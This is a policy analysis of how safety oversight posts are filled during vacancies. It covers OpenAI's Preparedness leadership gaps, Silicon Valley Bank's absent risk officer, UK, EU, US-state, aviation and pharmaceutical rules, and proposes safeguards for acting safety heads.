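OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, lost its single head and had one again within two years. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the head, MIT professor Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change publicly. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, and Tejal Patwardhan managed day-to-day operations, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Lilian Weng, another safety leader, also oversaw the work for a time, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). She left the company in November 2024.

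In mid-April 2025 Candela announced that he had become an intern on a healthcare team three weeks earlier, which puts his departure from the post in late March. OpenAI did not name a new head. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams, including those for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards, now shared the preparedness work. The company had put a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, in charge of safety governance. Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months, and its leadership was to rotate every year.

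Sam Altman began a public search for a head of preparedness on 27 December 2025. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) named Madry as the previous head and did not mention Candela. This implies that the post had been vacant for 17 months, but only nine had passed since Candela's departure. On 3 February 2026 Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. Tang's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* gives the date, and The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Altman calling him "by far the best candidate". The post had been without a permanent holder for a little over ten months.

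Madry's removal illustrates the risk of relying on one person. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry was at one point the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". If that is right, OpenAI could remove most of the safety staff's control by reassigning him. A committee is harder to disable this way, although executives who choose its members can still change its character.

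OpenAI still took precautions during the vacancy. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and applied the corresponding safeguards, without firm proof that the model had reached that level. One cautious decision is weak evidence of how the divided arrangement worked in general, particularly since outsiders don't know who argued for the decision or what else the group considered.

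Outsiders also had trouble finding out who was responsible. OpenAI's April 2025 update to its safety framework described the Safety Advisory Group but did not list its members. Obsolete learned of Agarwal's position from the spokesperson. One former employee said that even staff could not tell what the company had promised or "who was working on it". But the remark is undated, and the employee may have been describing a period when Preparedness still had a head, so dividing the role may not have caused the confusion.

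Rotation can spread a decision over several people even when only one of them is in charge at a time. Suppose the group's leader decides in January that a model is below a danger threshold, hands over in February, and the model causes harm in March. Her successor then has to explain a decision someone else made. But the successor also has less reason to defend that decision, and may be quicker to see that it was wrong. A signed record of each decision would keep this advantage while leaving the first leader answerable.

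Scandinaro's appointment did not clearly settle who decides which safeguards a model needs. SiliconANGLE reported that the new head would set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or restrictions. Ten months earlier, the spokesperson had described Agarwal as leading all decisions about which safeguards were necessary. OpenAI may have moved this duty to the new head, or both may now have it. Two independent judgements would be useful only if someone has settled what happens when they differ. Scandinaro's post is also part of Safety Systems, which came under an interim head in the reorganisation of July 2026.

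The search suggests that OpenAI wanted one person to lead the work again. That does not mean the company thought the divided arrangement had failed, since it also expected much more powerful models and may have had more work to lead.

### Silicon Valley Bank's missing risk officer

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is a better-documented case of a committee doing one senior person's job. The bank had about $212 billion in assets when its depositors fled in March 2023. Its chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, had stopped doing the job in April 2022 and left the company in October. Kim Olson took over in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023).

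For the eight months in between, a committee of senior risk officers covered the bank's risk management duties, at least on paper. Many were new, and in August they were "still completing baseline assessments", according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its 2023 review. Greg Becker, the bank's chief executive, told Congress that these officers reported to him and to the chair of the board's risk committee. He also said the bank had kept its former risk officer as a consultant for several months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former SVB chief says the Fed never discussed interest rate risk*.

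A strong risk officer should have challenged much of what the bank did in 2022. The bank had put customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In April it was breaching its own limit on this risk, and its managers responded by changing their assumptions about how long depositors would stay. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. From July the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and its managers switched to less demanding assumptions. They did not properly alert the board to the problem until November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

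By the end of the year, the bank had $15.2 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, up from $1.3 billion a year earlier. Its equity, which absorbs losses, was $15.5 billion. These figures come from a separate report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

The vacancy cannot explain all this, because the most dangerous decisions came before it. The bank bought most of the bonds between 2018 and 2021, and had repeatedly broken its long-term limits on interest rate risk since 2017. Over 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The board had little experience of large banks, and senior managers' pay rewarded short-term profit without accounting for risk.

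The vacancy was also partly a result of weak risk management. Supervisors and the bank had both concluded that the existing officer lacked the experience for such a large institution, so keeping her might not have helped. The studies of vacancies in federal agencies also have difficulty separating cause from effect. Filling the post did not save the bank either, though Olson had only about three months and inherited enormous losses.

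A capable officer in the post from April might still have made a difference, because the new assumptions and the removal of the hedges were recent choices that someone with enough standing could have opposed. The Federal Reserve's reviewers described the effect modestly, writing that such a vacancy "removes one layer of important internal oversight".

The bank's supervisors also had a many-hands problem. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had the authority to rate the bank, but it usually sought approval or consensus from the central bank's staff in Washington before changing a rating. When the bank outgrew the category for regional banks in 2021, its supervisory team expanded from about eight people to 20. The larger team soon found six faults in how the bank managed liquidity, its ability to pay depositors on demand. The previous team had given the bank the top rating for liquidity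 that May.

Yet the supervisors did not downgrade the bank until August 2022. They then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its management, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The larger team found more faults, as the calculation predicts, but seeking consensus slowed its response. The team also had more specialists and stricter standards, so its size was not the only reason it found more. The reviewers thought the root cause of the delays was hard to establish.

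Supervisors delayed acting on several matters, including the vacant risk officer post. They could have cited the bank for breaking a federal rule, but decided against it after consulting staff in Washington, because the bank was looking for a replacement. The Federal Reserve acknowledged in 2023 that David Beim's 2009 report on bank supervision had already described delay from a "consensus-driven culture".

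Most of this account comes from the Federal Reserve's review of its own conduct. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, has since commissioned a new outside review, and the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier review as rushed and limited in scope. In a letter of 14 July 2026, published on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), one committee member called the new review potentially wasteful because at least three government reviews had already covered the failure. The member also mentioned reports that the contractor had asked for two extensions.

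### One named person for each duty in British finance

British regulators try to prevent the many-hands problem by making financial firms decide in advance who is responsible for what. Since 2016 the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required banks to name a person for each senior management function, such as chief risk officer. That person normally needs approval before starting from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can penalise her personally, but only if they can show she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

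Under the regime, regulators can penalise an individual even when many others contributed to a failure. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system built by another company in the same group. The system broke down and locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he was responsible for supervising the supplier and had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank did so properly.

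When two people share a function, for instance as a job share, the regulators' guidance generally treats each of them as accountable for all of it, so neither can defend herself just by saying that the neglected half was the other's job. In the example of the tedious check, suppose joint accountability makes each of the three reviewers lose 16 units instead of four if nobody does it. Each then skips it a quarter of the time, and the chance that all three skip it falls from 12.5 per cent to 1.6 per cent. One clearly assigned reviewer would still be more reliable, but the check could be missed if she fell ill.

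When an absence is temporary or reasonably unforeseen, the "12-week rule" allows someone without the regulators' approval to perform the function for up to 12 weeks in any 12-month period. Until April 2026, a firm that needed cover for longer had to apply for approval and receive it within those 12 weeks. If the regulators were slow to decide, an otherwise suitable interim manager could have to step aside.

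The regulators proposed changes in July 2025 and put them into effect on 24 April 2026. According to the law firm HFW, a firm now has 12 weeks to submit an application, and the candidate can do the job until the regulators decide. The regulators have up to three months by law to decide, so an unapproved person could serve for about 25 weeks. But the PRA's median decision time fell from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later. With a 28-day decision, the total would be about 16 weeks.

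Several firms had asked for 24 to 26 weeks just to find a candidate. The PRA refused because a longer period might become normal and weaken firms' succession planning (*PS12/26*, 2026). The new rule allows nearly as much time in total as those firms wanted, but they must choose a candidate by the middle of that period. Firms may use the rule when someone leaves suddenly because of illness, poor performance or a move to a competitor, but not to cover an expected retirement.

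Under these rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have had to propose a candidate by July, because Izurieta stopped doing the job in April. It could not have left a committee in charge until December. But such a deadline could also push a firm into choosing badly, and the bank's trouble began with a risk officer who lacked the right experience.

The April changes also made interim managers more accountable. The conduct rules for senior managers now apply to anyone covering a function under the 12-week rule, and firms must report breaches to the regulator. One respondent to the consultation thought it unfair to judge an interim manager by the standard for a permanent one. The PRA replied that it already considers how long someone has been in the job and how much time they had to act. An interim manager who inherits a serious fault therefore need not fix it within days, but would find it harder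 to justify ignoring it for three months.

Further changes depend on Parliament. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April, proposed letting firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. Some respondents feared that this would let unsuitable people through under pressure from a firm's head office. The government also wants regulators to be able to specify when they will approve someone for a limited time or on conditions. A bank could then have an interim risk officer vetted by the regulators, with a known end date. In April the FCA expected to consult on the next phase later in the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), but the Treasury promised legislation only "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

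## What AI rules require and how a temporary or shared post can be safeguarded

The main AI rules cover who should hold safety duties, and the European Union's are the most specific. None of them sets a deadline for a frontier developer to propose a successor when its head of safety leaves. A British bank, by contrast, has 12 weeks to do so when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly.

### The EU Code of Practice

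The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) offers one way to meet those duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that signing is optional, that companies may show compliance in other ways, and that enforcement by the European Commission starts on 2 August 2026.

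Measure 8.1 of the code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A board committee oversees the whole process. Executives who run research or product development own the risks their work creates and manage them day to day. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they do this and assesses the risks. Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

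The monitoring executive "must not also be responsible for" research, product development or other core business that may produce the risk. A head of research can therefore manage the risks of her own models, but someone else must check how she does it. Jared Kaplan could own the risk as Anthropic's chief science officer if another executive monitored it. Mia Glaese could own the risk at OpenAI but could not monitor it while she leads research. Saachi Jain might qualify as the monitor if OpenAI counts her as part of its executive management, although she would be monitoring her own boss.

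Even a company that signs the code can depart from this separation. Regulators will presume that a company meets the measure if it adopts the whole arrangement, but a company may instead defend a different allocation as suitable for its structure. Smaller companies need only one executive for the monitoring work, and the code's provision for them does not repeat the ban on core business duties.

Under Measure 8.2, the board is expected to oversee the resources that people with these responsibilities receive, including staff, money, information and computing power. The measure does not mention how much time they have for the role. An officer with two posts could have a large team and a generous budget and still be too busy to read the test results. Measure 8.3 lists "sufficient independence" for risk staff, suitable incentives and freedom from retaliation as examples of a healthy risk culture,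 rather than requiring them.

None of these measures covers an absence. A signatory that left the monitoring post empty for long would probably breach Measure 8.1, because it would have assigned the responsibility to nobody. But the code does not specify how soon a signatory must fill the post, whether an acting holder is enough, or whether anyone must tell the AI Office about the vacancy.

### Three American states

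California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act follow a common template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). California's law has applied since January 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). All three require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it.

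The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures unreleased models and governs their internal use, according to the summary of California's version in Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. On staffing, the three laws require the developer to describe only how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A single officer, a committee or a weekly rota could each meet this requirement. The developer does not have to say who takes over when someone is away.

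New York and Illinois also require a large developer to file a statement naming a point of contact, a secondary contact and a tertiary contact. The wording is nearly identical in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Assembly's text of the final amendment, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the governor's signature. These contacts receive inquiries from government and could be lawyers with no say over releases, so listing three of them does not provide a succession plan for safety oversight.

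The developer must file again after a "material change" to the information. Officials would probably learn if a named contact left, but not if the developer lost a head of safety it had never listed. Both laws let the regulator decide what else the statement must contain, and Pozza and colleagues note that New York's new office can also make rules. The office could probably require developers to name the person who approves releases and to report a vacancy, without a new statute.

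Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. Under the earlier text of its law, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who implement the framework. An auditor could report under this clause that an acting head of safety had no written authority, or that nobody had held the post for months. But the audits are annual and, in that text, begin in 2028, so an audit might come long after a release affected by the vacancy.

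California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, but the protection may not cover everyone in a temporary or shared post. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists whistleblower protection among the main provisions of California's law. The protection covers an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious safety incidents. That includes an acting head of safety. It may not include a secondee who remains on another organisation's payroll, and an engineer who holds the duty one week in five might have to argue that it applies in the other four weeks. New York's amendment has no equivalent section.

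Whistleblower protection is also a poor substitute for security in the post. If a developer refused to make an acting head permanent because she had reported a danger, that might be retaliation, but she would have to show that her report was the reason. The company could reply that it had found a stronger candidate.

All three state laws also penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, and this provision could do more for continuity. In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer's framework said that a named deputy takes over within a week of a departure, the state could fine the developer for leaving the post empty. The risk of a fine also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave such a promise out.

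### OpenAI's own rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) specifies who decides in more detail than the state laws do. Staff send test results to the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who settles anything the group cannot. The chief executive or the designated person then makes the release decision, which the board's Safety and Security Committee can review and the board can reverse.

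The procedure has no deputy for the chair, no minimum number of members for a valid recommendation and no rule for absences. If the group gives no advice, the company's leadership can decide anyway, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This prevents the group from blocking a release by never meeting and lets the company act quickly in an emergency, but it also means that an absent chair or an unfilled seat removes an obstacle to release.

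The framework's appendix on decision-making does not mention a head of preparedness either. OpenAI could therefore go ten months with no permanent head of preparedness without breaking the appendix's rules.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the Preparedness team's work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and a spokesperson said in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement. The framework doesn't settle the matter because its appendix assigns duties to the advisory group and the leader of the safety organisation but not to the team.

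OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. On the same day, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU code. The new framework has a section on the allocation of responsibility, but it was published about two months before the reorganisation that put safety and research under one vice president. Even if the allocation matched the code's preferred separation in May, it may not now.

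If the newer of OpenAI's two documents is its official framework under state law, a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may not be enforceable.

| Rule | Who holds safety duties | Resources | Independence | Absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A board committee, executives and internal audit | Staff, money, information and computing power | The monitoring executive should not run research or products | No provision |
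| California's SB 53 | The developer decides | No provision | Whistleblower protection | No provision |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer decides, and names three contacts | No provision | No specific provision | Back-up contacts for official inquiries |
| Illinois's Act | The developer decides, names three contacts and has an auditor assess its senior staff's powers | No provision | Whistleblower protection; an auditor with no financial interest in the developer | Back-up contacts for official inquiries |
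| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | An advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides | The chief executive provides them | The board can reverse a decision | The chief executive can decide without the group |

### How airlines and drug companies cover absences

Large US airlines must notify their regulator, the FAA, within 10 days of any change or vacancy in five senior posts: director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector. Section 119.65 of the federal aviation regulations requires these airlines to have qualified people serving full time in each post. The airline's manual must state the duties and authority of each post and name the person who holds it.

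The full-time requirement limits an airline's ability to assign one person to two posts, and the notice lets the FAA ask who is covering the work. The FAA can approve fewer or different posts if the airline shows that it can still operate with the highest degree of safety, given its fleet, the kind of flights it operates and where it flies. Section 119.69, which covers charter companies and other smaller operators, does not require a director of safety. It requires only three posts, which need not be full time.

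The airline rule has gaps too. It sets no maximum length for a vacancy and does not require a deputy, although an airline with an empty post is out of compliance unless the FAA has accepted another arrangement. Section 119.67 specifies the experience required for four of the posts, but the director of safety has to meet only a general standard of competence.

European drug law concentrates on making sure somebody is always available. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a company that markets a medicine in the EU must have a qualified person for drug safety "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. This person must live and work in the EU and is responsible for the system that collects and assesses reports of side effects. Regulation 520/2012 requires the company to record the back-up arrangements for the qualified person's absence and to give that person enough authority to influence the system.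 Under European Medicines Agency guidance, regulators should be able to reach the qualified person at any hour, and this person should make sure the back-up has the information to do the job.

The qualified person may work for more than one company, so the drug rule protects better against a vacant post than against an overloaded post-holder. The airline rule gives more protection against overload but does not require a back-up.

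Suppose a qualified person is unavailable on 25 of 250 working days, and her back-up is also away a tenth of the time. If their absences are unrelated, both will be away on an average of 2.5 days a year (250 × 0.1 × 0.1). Taking their holidays at different times would reduce this further. But if both spend the same week at a conference, the post has no cover that week.

These rules show that companies can meet continuity requirements. They are much weaker evidence that the requirements prevent harm, because airlines and drug companies also follow many other safety rules. AI developers would find it harder to comply, since fewer people are qualified to judge an advanced model than to inspect an aircraft.

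The most important choice is what happens to a release when the safety post is empty. OpenAI's leadership can go ahead with a release without its advisory group. A stricter rule could suspend release decisions until a named deputy takes over, which would give the executives who want the release a reason to fill the post quickly. No study has tested either rule at an AI developer, but the stricter one seems better because an ordinary commercial release can usually wait a few days. It would need an exception for urgent repairs to models already in use.

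### Eight safeguards

A developer does not need a new law to protect a temporary or shared post. The table defines eight safeguards and lists the weakness each one addresses and what each one costs.

| Safeguard | What it involves | Weakness it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal written powers | A document gives the temporary holder every power of the permanent post | Staff doubt her authority or go to someone else | A poor choice can do as much damage as a poor permanent holder |
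| Fixed end date | The appointment runs for a stated period that executives cannot change alone | She doesn't know how far ahead to plan, or a short appointment drifts on for years | The company may have to change heads at a bad moment |
| Named deputy | The company decides in advance who takes over and keeps that person informed | An absence leaves the post empty | The deputy spends time keeping up with work she may never do |
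| Recusal | The holder leaves decisions about her own work to a named substitute | She would be reviewing her own choices | The person who knows the work best steps aside |
| Decision log | A dated record shows who decided, on what evidence, and who disagreed | Responsibility gets lost in a committee or a handover | Writing takes time, and fear of lawsuits may make entries vague |
| Direct line to the board | The holder can report to directors without asking her manager | A superior can hold back bad news | Directors need time to listen, and executives may confide in her less |
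| Protection from removal | Only the board can remove her early, and it must give written reasons | She may fear losing the post over an unwelcome finding | The company finds it harder to replace someone who does the job badly |
| Limits on a secondee's return | For a set period she does not go back to work connected with what she assessed | Her home employer could reward or punish her findings | Fewer people volunteer, and employers lend fewer staff |

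The evidence for these safeguards is mostly indirect. The direct reporting line has the best support, from research on banks whose risk officers reported to the board. Research on internal auditors who expect to move into management gives some support to limits on return. The other six recommendations are judgements, and no study of temporary safety officials directly supports them.

Some of the safeguards depend on each other. Protection from removal does little for an acting head who wants the permanent job, since executives can choose someone else when her term ends. If a board committee chooses the permanent head, she has to impress the committee rather than the executives. A fixed end date is also weak if executives alone can extend it, because she then needs their approval for each extension.

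The date an acting head's term ends also matters. If it ends on the day of a release, her successor has to deal with whatever goes wrong. If it runs for several more months, she remains answerable while the first evidence from users comes in. No study supports a specific number of months, so the length is a matter of judgement.

A short log entry can record the model version, the tests the holder saw, her decision, her reasons and any objections. At half an hour each, 20 entries for a release would take 10 hours. Under the EU code, signatories are already asked to keep track of "key decisions" about systemic risk, and OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Neither requires the record to name the person who decided, the detail an investigator would most need after a rotating chair had left the post.

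A direct line to the board is useful only if the directors can understand what the head of safety tells them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, covers safety practices across the company. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, who has worked at CAISI, will join it. A director with that background can judge a technical dispute himself, while others might have to ask the executives whose decision the head of safety is challenging.

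None of these safeguards gives an overloaded holder more time, except a deputy who has hours to spare.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer's head of safety leaves six weeks before the company plans to release a model. Her post carries the power to delay the release and to report to the board. None of the AI rules obliges the company to announce her departure, unless she was one of its named contacts. Her successor will need about 150 hours to review this model's tests and safeguards. The company is considering three people:

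- The deputy has worked in the safety team for three years and designed the model's biological tests. She needs 10 hours a week to run her own group, and would like the permanent job.
- The research vice president led the model's training, and his bonus depends partly on releases. He can spare eight hours a week.
- The evaluator is on loan for another four months from a non-profit testing organisation, which hopes to work with the developer again. She is free full time but would need two weeks to learn the company's systems.

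The deputy can spend 30 hours of a 40-hour week on the review, or 180 hours over the six weeks. The vice president can spend 8 hours a week, or 48 hours in total. The evaluator has four useful weeks, or 160 hours.

| | Deputy | Research vice president | Evaluator on loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Safety staff follow her; other departments may not | The whole company listens to him | Little standing inside the company |
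| Independence | Wants the permanent job and designed some of the tests | Trained the model and gains from its release | No stake in this model, but her employer wants more work |
| Available hours (150 needed) | 180 | 48 | 160 |
| Knowledge | Knows the tests and the staff | Knows the model best | Knows testing but not the company |
| Answerability | The board can question and discipline her | The board can do the same, but he would be defending his own model | Her home employer controls her career, and she leaves in four months |

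The vice president has the most authority and knows the model best, but he has less than a third of the hours and would be approving his own work. Freeing him from his other duties would give him 240 hours, but he would still have that conflict of interest. The EU code's preferred arrangement would also rule him out as the monitor.

The evaluator has 160 hours, which is barely enough for the review. Two days of illness would leave her with 144, too few to finish it. If the model caused harm in its fifth month, she would already be back at her home employer.

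The deputy is the best choice, provided that the evaluator reviews the biological tests. This ranking puts independence and time ahead of authority because the board can grant the deputy authority by letter but can't undo the vice president's part in building the model. No study supports that exact order of priorities.

The board's safety committee should appoint the deputy for six months and give her written power to delay the release. During that time, only the committee can remove her, and it must give written reasons. The committee will also choose the permanent head itself. The deputy can call the committee's chair at any time. She keeps a decision log, and a senior member of her group is ready to take over if she falls ill.

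She takes no part in judging the biological tests, which account for 30 of the 150 hours. The evaluator reviews them and reports to the committee, and both women must approve the release. The evaluator's employer agrees not to assign her any work for the developer for a year after she returns.

The deputy now has 120 hours of reviewing and 10 hours of log entries. At 30 hours a week, that takes a little over four weeks and leaves 50 hours in reserve, enough to cover a week of illness. The evaluator can finish her 30 hours in the third week, once she has learned the systems.

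These safeguards have drawbacks. The deputy's own group loses three-quarters of her time for more than a month, and someone new to the company judges the biological tests. If the deputy does the job badly, the executives will have to persuade the committee before they can replace her. To match the EU code's preferred arrangement, the company would also have to make her part of its executive management, at least while she holds the post.

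The choice would change if the deputy had designed nearly all of the model's tests and safeguards. If she had to step aside from 120 of the 150 hours, for example, she would hold the title while the evaluator made most of the judgements. The evaluator should then have the acting post instead, with the same written powers and protection. The deputy knows the company better, but that knowledge would be more useful in helping the evaluator. The evaluator would need 130 of her 160 hours for the review and the log, and the deputy's back-up could review the rest. The evaluator's loan would also have to last six months so that she was still there to answer for the decision. The switch should probably come when the deputy has to step aside from about half the work, though no study supports that judgement either.

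If the deadline were shorter, whoever became acting head should use her power to delay the release. With two weeks left, the deputy would have 60 hours and the vice president 16, while the evaluator would still be learning the systems. Even if all three shared the work and ignored every conflict of interest, they would have 76 hours for a 150-hour review.
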